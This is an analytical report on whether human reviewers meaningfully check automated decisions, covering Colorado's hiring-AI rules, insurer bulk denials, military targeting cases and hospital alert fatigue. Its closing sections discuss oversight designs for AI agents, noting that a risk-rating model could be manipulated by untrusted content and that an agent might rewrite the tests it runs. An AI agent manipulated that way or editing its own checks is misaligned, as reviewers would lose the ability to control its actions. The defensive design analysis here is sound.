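*Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted text of Rule 6.2, under which a score, ranking or recommendation about a person is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision if the employer reviews it before or during the decision-making process. If a recruiter saw an applicant's score, the state assumes the score mattered unless the employer can show otherwise.

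The employer can rebut the presumption by showing that the person deciding independently analysed substantial information other than the score and had "the time reasonably necessary" to do so. It can also show that this person had the authority and expertise to conduct their own review, or that the final decision went against the system's output.

In one example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews each candidate and also looks at their AI scores. The presumption applies because the manager saw the scores, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence that the manager also considered the work samples and interviews. The employer would have no such evidence if the manager hired the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

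Whether the reviewer had enough time was added to the test only after the attorney general's first draft. That draft, in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), offered two versions of the test, neither of which mentioned time. One version did suggest a useful piece of evidence, a record of the decision-maker's independent judgement made before seeing the system's output.

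The table compares what the different rules require of a real review.

| Rule | What the reviewer needs or must do | Mentions time for the review |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection guidelines | Authority and competence to change the decision; consider all relevant data | No |
| UK Act of 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement", taking account of profiling | No |
| California | Understand the output; analyse it and other relevant information; authority to change the decision | No |
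| EU AI Act | Competence, training, authority and support | No |
| Colorado | Independent analysis of substantial information; authority and expertise | Yes |

Even Colorado's list, as Staney quotes it, omits one of the conditions for a meaningful approval: that refusing should carry no penalty. A recruiter with enough time and full authority could still know that their manager counts the vacancies they fill each week. Staney, who has worked in recruiting for 20 years, writes that "we tracked how fast" recruiters worked, but he can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they had decided on a candidate.

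The Act also leaves a gap by excluding tools that people use only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. A summary can leave out a fact that would have changed the reviewer's mind, so a manager who reads only AI-written summaries of applications may depend on the software as much as one who reads only scores.

The presumption determines whether the Act applies, not whether the decision was fair. If the Act applies, a rejected applicant must receive an explanation that includes the system's role within 30 days. Applicants who ask for a human review must get one within 45 days, and AI "may not assist" in that review. This would rule out the shortcut that OpenAI's contractors took.

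Crenshaw (2026) objected to the timetable in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, and asked for at least 12 months between publication of the final rules and the compliance deadline. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise does not bind future enforcement. He also complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance. Cost matters because the cheapest way to comply may be to document quick reviews better rather than make them longer.

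Enforcement may not begin in January. The National Law Review reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had challenged Colorado's earlier AI law, and that a federal court paused enforcement on April 27, 2026, at the joint request of xAI and the attorney general. Staney says the pause lasts until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the rules were not yet final in early December.

### Green's objection and the case for keeping records

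In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 such policies. He found that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He argues that the policies can make matters worse, because governments can adopt flawed systems more easily when officials can say that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame can fall on that person instead of on whoever chose the software.

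Cigna is a private company, but its use of PxDx fits Green's description well. The signature on van Terheyden's letter made a lookup of codes seem like a doctor's judgement. Green proposes that agencies show that an algorithm suits the decision, and that the proposed oversight works in practice, before they adopt a system. The public would then have a say in whether to adopt it. Robodebt should have failed at the first stage, because averaging was unsound however carefully an officer reviewed the result.

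One reply to Green is that the law can require evidence of each review, to make empty reviews easier to detect. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment that the graduate student Kerry Thornhill filed on Colorado's rules, proposes keeping records of what human reviewers considered. The EU AI Act already requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and organisations that use these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

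Such records can expose impossible claims. Suppose an employer says that one manager spent five minutes on each of 400 applications, which would take more than 33 hours, but the log shows that the manager decided all of them in a single day.

But Cigna already kept detailed records of its doctors' speed and used them for monthly scorecards. The public learned of the bulk sign-offs only after journalists obtained the records. Records therefore deter empty review only if someone outside the company has the power and time to read them. Only the attorney general can enforce Colorado's law, and companies get 60 days to fix a violation.

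Records also address only part of Green's objection. They can show that a reviewer opened the file and spent six minutes on it, but not that the reviewer would have noticed a mistake. Planting errors in some files would test whether reviewers catch them.

### Why scandals can't show how common this is

Most of what the public knows about bulk approval comes from leaks, lawsuits and inquiries. Journalists had reason to report on a doctor who denied 121,000 claims in two months, but not on one who read every file. These cases prove that an organisation can run an approval step for years while barely examining individual decisions, but they don't show how common this is.

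Not all of Cigna's claims go through PxDx, and ProPublica could not establish how many of those that do are paid and how many go to doctors for denial. Former insurance executives said similar systems exist across the industry, and Muney said his team had built one at UnitedHealthcare. UnitedHealthcare did not directly say whether it uses such a system.

A regulator could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of denials from every insurer in a state, including those nobody has complained about. The insurers would have to disclose how long each review took and what the reviewer opened. Independent doctors could then decide the same claims again without seeing the original result. The sample would show how many denials were wrong and whether insurers with faster reviews made more mistakes.

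## Case reports of weapons decisions made under time pressure

Nobody outside a military can randomly sample its strikes, so most evidence on how officers approve them comes from official inquiries and leaks.

In the three best-known cases, the reviewers were short of time for different reasons. American soldiers in Kuwait in 2003 had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was heading for them. Israeli officers choosing targets in Gaza reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each because there were so many. In 2026, an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran. The site had been in the US military's files for years, so any hurry came from the schedule of the war.

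### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, and its computer classifies them as aircraft or missiles. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified both planes as enemy missiles.

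In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry into the Tornado incident. The computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad enough to cover many kinds of missile from around the world, and the descending Tornado met them. The plane also failed to answer the battery's electronic request for identification, probably because of an onboard fault. The battery's crew concluded that they were under attack and fired.

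The crew could have held their fire, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and this crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. The crew also had little to check the classification against, because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could not see the wider airspace. Waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

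Probably no one approved the shot at White's plane. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready so that the crew could fire if they had to. But the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready, so the order had the same effect as approving the launch.

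The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It counted nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was protecting, and Patriot engaged all nine. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same weeks. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to airspace with many friendly planes.

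Trusting the computer was dangerous even if it was very accurate, partly because friendly sorties far outnumbered missiles. The board counted 41,000 sorties and nine real missiles. If the computer mistook only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so almost a third of the "missiles" on the screen would be friendly aircraft. A crew trained for a war with hundreds of real missiles would have no reason to expect this.

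The two inquiries identified several of the same causes, including poor electronic identification and crews' limited view of the airspace. Neither could separate the effect of the crews' trust in the system from that of these technical failures. The science board recommended giving operators more control. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, has argued that control alone doesn't help much if crews lack the expertise to know when the computer is wrong.

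### How the Navy used Aegis

The US Navy's Aegis system does similar work from ships. Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita compared the two systems in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), a report for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They attribute much of the difference in practice to the services that ran the systems rather than to the machines. The Army leaned towards automatic operation and taught its crews to trust it. The Navy expected its officers to understand and direct the automation, and reserved full automation for attacks too fast or too heavy for people to handle.

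The Navy's approach suggests that an organisation can keep its reviewers engaged even when the system can act without them. Comparing it with the Patriot can't show how much safer it is, though, because the two systems work in different conditions. A ship's combat centre has more people than a Patriot control van, and the Navy's ships did not face the same stream of returning aircraft during the 2003 invasion.

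In 1988, the Aegis-equipped cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. The *Vincennes* crew misread correct data, whereas the Patriot crew in Kuwait accepted a wrong classification from their computer, so more human control would have addressed only the Patriot crew's mistake.

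### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner, *Local Call*, on Israeli software called Lavender. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

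According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found that the software was right about 90% of the time. After that, officers could adopt its lists without examining why it had chosen each person. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on a target and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." Another described superiors shouting for more targets.

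One person would need about 26 eight-hour shifts to check 37,000 names at 20 seconds each, and about 770 shifts at ten minutes each. The reporting doesn't specify how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, so these figures only illustrate how much time a quick check saves.

More time would not have helped if the officers had kept making the same check. They mainly confirmed that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks and any woman on the list was a mistake. If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. Checking each target's sex would catch any women among them but none of the men, however carefully the officer did it. To catch a man the software had marked wrongly, the officer would have had to look at the intelligence about him.

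The army rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. That is compatible with the officers' account, which described what they did in practice. But the two sides disagree about what Lavender produced, and outsiders can't settle that without seeing the software or its records.

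In December 2024, *The New York Times* described an order from October 7, 2023 that let mid-ranking officers approve strikes expected to endanger up to 20 civilians. The newspaper had reviewed military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. Its report fits what Abraham's sources said about looser limits on civilian deaths, but it doesn't confirm the 20-second reviews.

In February 2025, the Associated Press interviewed an Israeli intelligence officer who had caught a mistake during review. A spreadsheet attached to several people's profiles, apparently as evidence against them, was a list of students taking an exam. He noticed because he opened the file, which the officers in Abraham's report said they did not have to do. Both accounts can be true, since practice may have varied between units and over time.

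In August 2025, *The Guardian*, *+972* and *Local Call* reported on an Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of May. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 deaths. The number of fighters listed is equal to about 17% of the ministry's count, but this percentage doesn't show Lavender's error rate, because strikes on correctly identified fighters also kill bystanders and the army may not have identified every fighter it killed. The reports include no log of review times, so the 20-second figure still comes from testimony.

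### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The time officers spent reviewing each target can't be calculated from the first day's rate of roughly one every 86 seconds, because many people can review targets at the same time and planners choose most fixed targets long before a war starts. No public record shows how long anyone spent on a target.

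The Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the buildings hit that morning. The research group Airwars has identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, according to the Associated Press (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 182.

The school shared a block with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of it. A fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Later satellite images show three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* reports that online maps labelled the building as a school.

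On March 11, The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of the US military's investigation. Officers at Central Command, the headquarters running the war, had set the coordinates for the strike using outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the building as a military target. Officers are supposed to check the agency's old data against recent images from another agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had done so.

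The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, says that an analyst noticed the school in 2019 but recorded the change in a software tool not connected to the official target database. Officials later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late.

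The military also keeps a no-strike list of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon office that was updating the list, told the Associated Press that people there knew it was out of date. Hegseth cut that office after he took charge, and the updating stopped. Zhang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* that Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm went from ten people to one. An officer who checked the school against an incomplete list could have failed to find it and gone ahead. The decision to cut staff would have caused that failure, even with no time pressure on the officer.

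### Whether AI chose the target

Because the campaign relied on Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software, many people suspected AI had picked the school. Officials told *The New York Times* that this was unlikely and that the mistake looked like ordinary human error. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports the same view from former military officials and people familiar with the campaign. The military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base was a fixed site that had probably long been on a target list.

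Other accounts give AI a larger role in the campaign. Citing earlier reports, The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *The New York Times* says Claude does not directly create targets but helps intelligence officers identify points of interest. O'Connor mentions reports that blame the strike partly on over-reliance on AI. None of these accounts says the school was on the target list because Maven or Claude suggested it.

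Even if AI did not choose the school, it could have contributed by giving reviewers more targets to check at once. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review each case. He was speaking about these systems in general and gave no figure.

Albergotti argues that AI might have prevented the strike, since software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel. This takes little human time. Military experts told him that reviewers normally look over targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for such a comparison if something seems wrong. Nobody has said publicly whether anyone did. Without one, a reviewer who saw only a current picture of buildings inside a military compound might not have noticed anything odd.

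### The warnings in the database

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises a July CNN report based on three unnamed sources. According to CNN, the software that officers use to develop targets contained alerts warning reviewers that the intelligence on Iran was years old and needed checking again, but senior commanders bypassed the alerts and approved the strikes.

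CNN's Zachary Cohen reported on the subject again on July 16, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Two of the sources said that commanders ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

If this is right, the case is clearer than most, because the system flagged the need for a check and someone with the authority to order it decided that it would take too long. Unlike the Patriot crew, who had a minute and might have died if they waited, the commanders could have left the building off the first day's list, since it could not move. That would have lost them some surprise at the naval base next door, whose crews and boats could have moved by the second day.

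A US official told CNN that the failures behind the strike went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. President Trump has said he doubts anyone will ever be able to say what happened, but he conceded in July that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been responsible.

### Old data or skipped checks

The first explanation for Minab is that the data was bad and a slower process would also have missed the error. The best evidence for this is that officials reviewed the building several times in peacetime and the entry stayed wrong. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade also began with outdated information, and *The New York Times* notes that military planners had assumed the CIA had verified the site.

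The rival explanation is that commanders skipped a check that would have worked in order to save time. CNN's sources say this directly. The check would plausibly have worked, because an analyst who searched for the site online could easily have found a labelled map and the school's own website.

The two explanations are compatible. The old entry explains how the school got onto the list, and the bypassed warning may explain why it was still there on February 28. They differ only on what would have happened if someone had obeyed the warning, which depends on what checking again would have involved. Comparing old and new images or searching public sources would probably have revealed the school, but a check that only confirmed the building was still standing and still matched the database could easily have missed it, as the earlier reviews did.

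Based on the public evidence, haste probably removed a real chance to catch the mistake, but nobody yet knows how good that chance was. A few anonymous people are the source for the claim that commanders skipped the check, and whether it would have worked is inferred from how visible the school was.

Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | Would suggest the data would have passed anyway | Would suggest that haste made the difference |
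|---|---|---|
| The log of warnings | One general notice covered most of the target list | A warning was attached to this site, and someone dismissed it |
| Records of the earlier reviews | Analysts studied recent images and still passed the building | Nobody had looked at recent images |
| Other old entries that analysts did check again before the war | They removed almost none | They removed many, including civilian buildings near bases |
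| A repeat of the review on similar sites | Analysts with plenty of time still approve them | Analysts with plenty of time refuse them, and hurried ones approve them |

The first row matters because commanders could have learned little about any one target from a warning that appeared on nearly all of them. Nurses and doctors get used to dismissing constant alerts, and commanders may have done the same. In that case, the system would be partly at fault, because so much of its data was out of date that the warnings no longer stood out.

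The last row adapts the test that Reid and colleagues propose, in which reviewers judge past cases with known answers. The Pentagon could run it without waiting for anyone to testify. It would mix sites that have since become schools or clinics with entries that are still correct, and give half the analysts the time limits that applied before February 28. The test would have to exclude the Minab school, because every analyst would now recognise it.

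### An investigation nobody has published

The officer who led the independent investigation gave Central Command an initial report in April, according to members of Congress. Democratic senators demanded the findings on July 13 (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff the report would not be released until after the midterm elections on November 3, although it had been almost finished for months (relayed by Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). The Pentagon had still not released it by November 26, according to O'Connor.

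After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened in less than a month.

The military may not have collected all the evidence it would need. Analysts usually assess an important strike in three stages, and in the last they review all the relevant satellite images and other intelligence. Cohen reports that the first two stages were complete within a week, but that nobody had ordered the third by early July. His sources called this unprecedented for such a strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources said they could have.

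The same sources say Central Command has allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews. American forces have kept striking Iran, and commanders who approve those strikes may be using other entries from the same database. Whichever explanation of Minab is correct, it would help them to know which entries are old and what a second check usually finds.

### What case reports leave out

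Like the scandals over bulk sign-off, these cases became public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often reviewers fail. Even an error rate of one in 1,000 would mean 13 wrong targets out of 13,000. The Minab strike therefore doesn't show that the process failed more often than the slower processes of earlier wars.

Successful refusals rarely become public, and those that do may take years. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. Few people outside the Soviet military heard about the incident until the 1990s. Any officer who removed a school from an American target list in February 2026 would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

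The 2003 Patriot reports are unusual because the Defense Science Board gave some totals: nine missiles, about 41,000 sorties and a small number of mistakes. But the totals don't include the number of times a crew saw a false missile on the screen and held fire, which is needed to calculate how often crews caught such errors.

The accounts of Lavender and Minab are also hard to assess because their sources are anonymous. Several news organisations have reported that old data led to the Minab strike, but they may have spoken to some of the same people, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. The sources may also have reasons to stress one cause over another. An intelligence officer might prefer to blame commanders who ignored a warning, a commander might prefer to blame a database that somebody else maintains, and people who work on targeting software have a reason to say it was not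 involved. Their accounts may still be accurate, and the preliminary findings fit the satellite images, which anyone can check, but outsiders cannot check why a commander dismissed a warning.

Defenders of faster targeting also lack totals to support their case. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that there is no evidence that Maven has made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that a military that doesn't assess the effects of its AI-assisted operations can't know whether its tools are making things better or worse.

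The Pentagon could release some of the missing numbers without naming any targets. It could publish how many entries its reviewers checked before February 28, how many carried a warning about old data, and how many the reviewers removed.

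## Designs that send fewer decisions to the reviewer

If an organisation can't give its reviewers more time, it can send them fewer decisions. In Turan's model, this helped when the software choosing the cases had some skill. Hospitals have tried it for years, mostly by switching off prescribing alerts that doctors ignore.

### Switching off alerts

In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for drug interactions of intermediate severity and kept only those for severe interactions. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before and after the change. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%, and the alert acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%.

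That small rise may not mean anyone was paying more attention. These are the figures for orders that set off a single alert:

| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Drug allergy | 21.4% | 17.9% |

If clinicians had always accepted 3.9% of severe interaction alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same rise even if nobody read the rest more carefully. The hospital's data couldn't separate the two kinds before the change, so this explanation is still possible. After the change, clinicians also cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to these interaction alerts. Some of the additional cancellations might have protected patients, but the study did not measure harm.

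Gunma University Hospital in Japan surveyed its doctors about prescription alerts before removing any. In the survey, 55% of respondents said they sometimes dismissed alerts without examining them (Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025, *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*). The hospital then removed two types of alert, which together had appeared about 13,000 times a month. One type flagged powerful drugs, and the other appeared when a prescription of seven or more drugs would reduce the hospital's payment.

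In Takizawa and colleagues' analysis, the share of prescriptions with seven or more drugs rose by about half a percentage point after the change. The rise was statistically significant, although they conclude that prescribing did not change significantly. The unpopular alert had apparently led some doctors to prescribe fewer drugs. The hospital saw no resulting harm to patients, but the study did not test whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

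A hospital can also make its alerts more precise instead of removing a whole class of them. University Hospitals Leuven in Belgium used to check for interacting drugs within seven days before or after a new prescription, whatever the drugs were. According to *The Impact of Customized Screening Intervals* (2024), it then set separate intervals for common or important combinations. Alerts fell from 9.8 to 6.3 per 100 prescriptions, which meant about 200 fewer false alarms a day, with no loss of sensitivity.

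*Pilot evaluation of an optimized context-specific drug-drug interaction alerting system* reports the largest improvement in acceptance, from a study of four departments in a university hospital. Doctors accepted 52.4% of alerts from a new system that took account of the patient's circumstances, up from 2.2%. In the departments that kept the old system, they accepted 2.5%. A hospital-wide change is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement, but the new system also had a different alert design, new severity ratings and a follow-up system, any of which could have contributed.

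Repeated alerts are an obvious target for removal. Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital, where clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of these alerts. They have not tested this, and a record of a past dose does not show that the patient tolerated the drug.

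The best evidence that fewer alerts can improve care comes from nine Dutch intensive care units. In 2018 and 2019, the units switched in random order to software that warned only about drug combinations that are high-risk in intensive care. Patients received 26.2 such combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new software and 35.6 without it. After adjustment for differences between units and patients, the reduction was 12%. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German-language review, also reports that stays in intensive care were shorter and that staff more often monitored the risky combinations properly.

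Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. The other four gained alerts, so the result supports choosing alerts well but can't show how much removing the other alerts helped. Even so, the trial measured which drugs patients received, not just how doctors responded to alerts. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the researchers published lists of which alerts to keep and which to switch off, so other intensive care units don't have to make their own.

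Few studies measure what happens to patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, found that 10 of 13 randomised trials and 48 of 56 other studies reported no patient outcomes. Hospitals may not measure them either. Staff interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* said their organisation counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and gave accurate information. The organisation retired few old alerts.

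### Alerts graded by severity

Tiering means interrupting people only for the most serious problems and showing the rest less forcefully. *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, a presentation slide, compares a hospital site that used tiers with one that didn't. Doctors at the tiered site accepted 100% of the most serious alerts because the software blocked the order, compared with 34% at the other site. The second-level alerts are a more informative comparison because doctors could override them. Doctors accepted 29% of these at the tiered site and 11% at the other, although the sites may have differed in other ways.

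Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a Shanghai hospital with three tiers. In 2024, its software flagged about 124,000 prescriptions:

| Tier | What the doctor must do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1.0% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
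| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.9% |

The reminders stopped almost no prescriptions, so the hospital might lose little by removing them. But the tiers covered different problems, so turning a reminder into a warning would not necessarily stop half of the prescriptions that trigger it. Tang and colleagues also judged prescriptions by the software's own rules and did not measure patient outcomes.

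Less intrusive alerts can lose their effect too. At a Seoul hospital, alerts appeared under the line where the doctor was typing instead of in a pop-up. Cha, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, found that doctors overrode 61.9% of 2.7 million alerts, a low rate for such systems. Overrides began to rise after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was about five percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve.

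A single well-chosen interruption can still change decisions. *Implementation of an interruptive electronic health record alert improves optimal antibiotic prescribing* tested an alert for patients with bacterial sinusitis. The software first ran the alert silently to record what doctors did without it, then began interrupting them. The share of patients who received the best antibiotic treatment rose from 7% to 30%, and doctors typically took seven seconds to respond to the alert.

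People may still answer well-chosen alerts incorrectly. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, primary care practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest. Yet about a third of the overrides that reviewers examined were inappropriate. The sample came from the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates, so the figure for all clinicians may be lower.

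### Allow, block or ask

Designers of AI agents can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether that harm could be undone. The software allows actions that are easy to reverse, blocks those the organisation would never accept, and asks a person about the rest. Blocking saves the reviewer's attention as well as preventing harm. If nobody should ever approve deleting the company's backups, asking a tired reviewer only creates a chance that they will approve it by mistake.

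*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends matching the level of approval to the risk of each action. Agents may read data without approval, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS recommends setting the risk level with fixed rules, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into rating a dangerous request as safe.

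Fixed rules need to be based on the circumstances as well as the command. Deleting a file is easy to reverse if the project keeps old versions, but not if the file was the only copy. Harm can also come from a combination of steps. Reading a password changes nothing, but the agent might then include it in a web request. AWS's stricter tier for outside messages would help only if the software classified the web request as a message.

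A company that followed AWS's baseline could also overwhelm its reviewers if it required a person to approve each low-risk change, because such changes make up much of a coding agent's work.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, includes a report on managing AI agents. Its ten principles include human oversight and interruptibility, as well as least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access it needs. An agent with no access to the payment system never has to ask a reviewer to approve a payment. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is much more mature for some principles than for others.

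Guidance like this records what specialists recommend, but it is not evidence that following it helps reviewers catch more errors. Getting that evidence would take a trial in which reviewers handled the same actions with and without the sorting.

### From 500 requests to 20

Suppose a reviewer has two hours a day to handle 500 requests, five of them dangerous. That allows about 14 seconds per request. If a filter sends the reviewer only 20 of those requests, each can get six minutes. The table uses assumed catch rates of 20% for dangerous requests reviewed in about 15 seconds and 90% for those reviewed in six minutes.

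| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Time for each | Dangerous requests seen | Caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 500 | 14 seconds | 5 | 1.0 |
| Good filter, two hours of review | 20 | 6 minutes | 4 | 3.6 |
| Good filter, five minutes of review | 20 | 15 seconds | 4 | 0.8 |
| Poor filter, two hours of review | 20 | 6 minutes | 1 | 0.9 |

With a good filter and the full two hours, the reviewer catches more than three times as many dangerous requests as without a filter. If a manager sees only 20 requests in the queue and cuts the review time to five minutes, the reviewer does slightly worse than with no filter. The filter therefore helps only if the reviewer keeps enough of the time it saves.

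The catch rates are invented, but both kinds of filter are plausible. Anthropic's classifier caught most of the clearly dangerous commands in one test, but missed most of the unauthorised actions it evaluated in another.

### Approving plans and limits in advance

A reviewer can also approve a plan before work starts, or set limits within which the system may act. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single actions, which suggests that many of them do consider the plan. A reviewer who instead sets a budget or a list of permitted folders knows which actions are ruled out, but not which of the remaining ones the system will take.

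Like batching, advance approval lets one act of consent cover many actions. But unlike batched decisions, which the reviewer could read, these decisions don't exist yet, so the reviewer has to be able to foresee what the consent covers. They should be able to name the worst thing the system could do with the permission, though they don't need to predict every action.

| What the reviewer approves | Can they foresee the worst result? |
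|---|---|
| Run any Python command | No, because a command could do almost anything |
| Run this project's tests | Only if the agent can't rewrite the tests |
| Spend up to $50 per order | No, because there is no limit on the number of orders |
| Spend up to $500 in total this week, with two named suppliers | Mostly, because the loss can't exceed $500 |

The Patriot officer who ordered the launchers to ready in 2003 gave a kind of advance approval, apparently without foreseeing that the system would then fire.

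AWS calls standing permissions "persistent trust grants" and recommends tying each one to a specific command, resource or range of settings. It advises against wildcard grants, which cover every future operation of one type. The organisation should be able to inspect and revoke grants. High-risk actions should either not qualify or need fresh approval at set intervals. Fresh approval matters because permission to delete records, for example, may be safe while the project uses a test database but not after someone connects it to the live one.

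The software also has to enforce the limit. If a user tells an agent in conversation to spend no more than $500, the agent could still overspend by mistake, whereas a prepaid card with $500 on it will stop the spending at that amount.

Experimental support for advance approval is weak so far. Standing rules did worst in Yan's trial, but most of them only required the assistant to ask, so the trial barely tested firm limits. A better test would give some reviewers a spending cap or a restricted folder, have others approve each action, and compare the resulting harm.

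### Delays and undo

Some systems put the human on the loop, which means they act without waiting for consent but leave time to correct a mistake. With a delay window, the software announces an action and carries it out later unless someone objects. With undo, it acts immediately and keeps what is needed to reverse the action.

Both the length of a delay window and what happens when nobody responds matter. At the Shanghai hospital, a doctor who disagreed with a warning had to give a reason. If a pharmacist was online, they then had 30 seconds to object before the software issued the prescription. Tang and colleagues report that 1,384 prescriptions went to pharmacists. Time ran out on 295 (about one in five), and 221 of those went ahead.

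AWS recommends the opposite default. If the reviewer doesn't answer in time, the system should ask someone else or take a safe fallback, typically blocking the action. This restores a true approval step, along with its delays. The delay is probably worth it for a large bank transfer, but blocking an order for a drug that a patient urgently needs could do more harm than issuing it.

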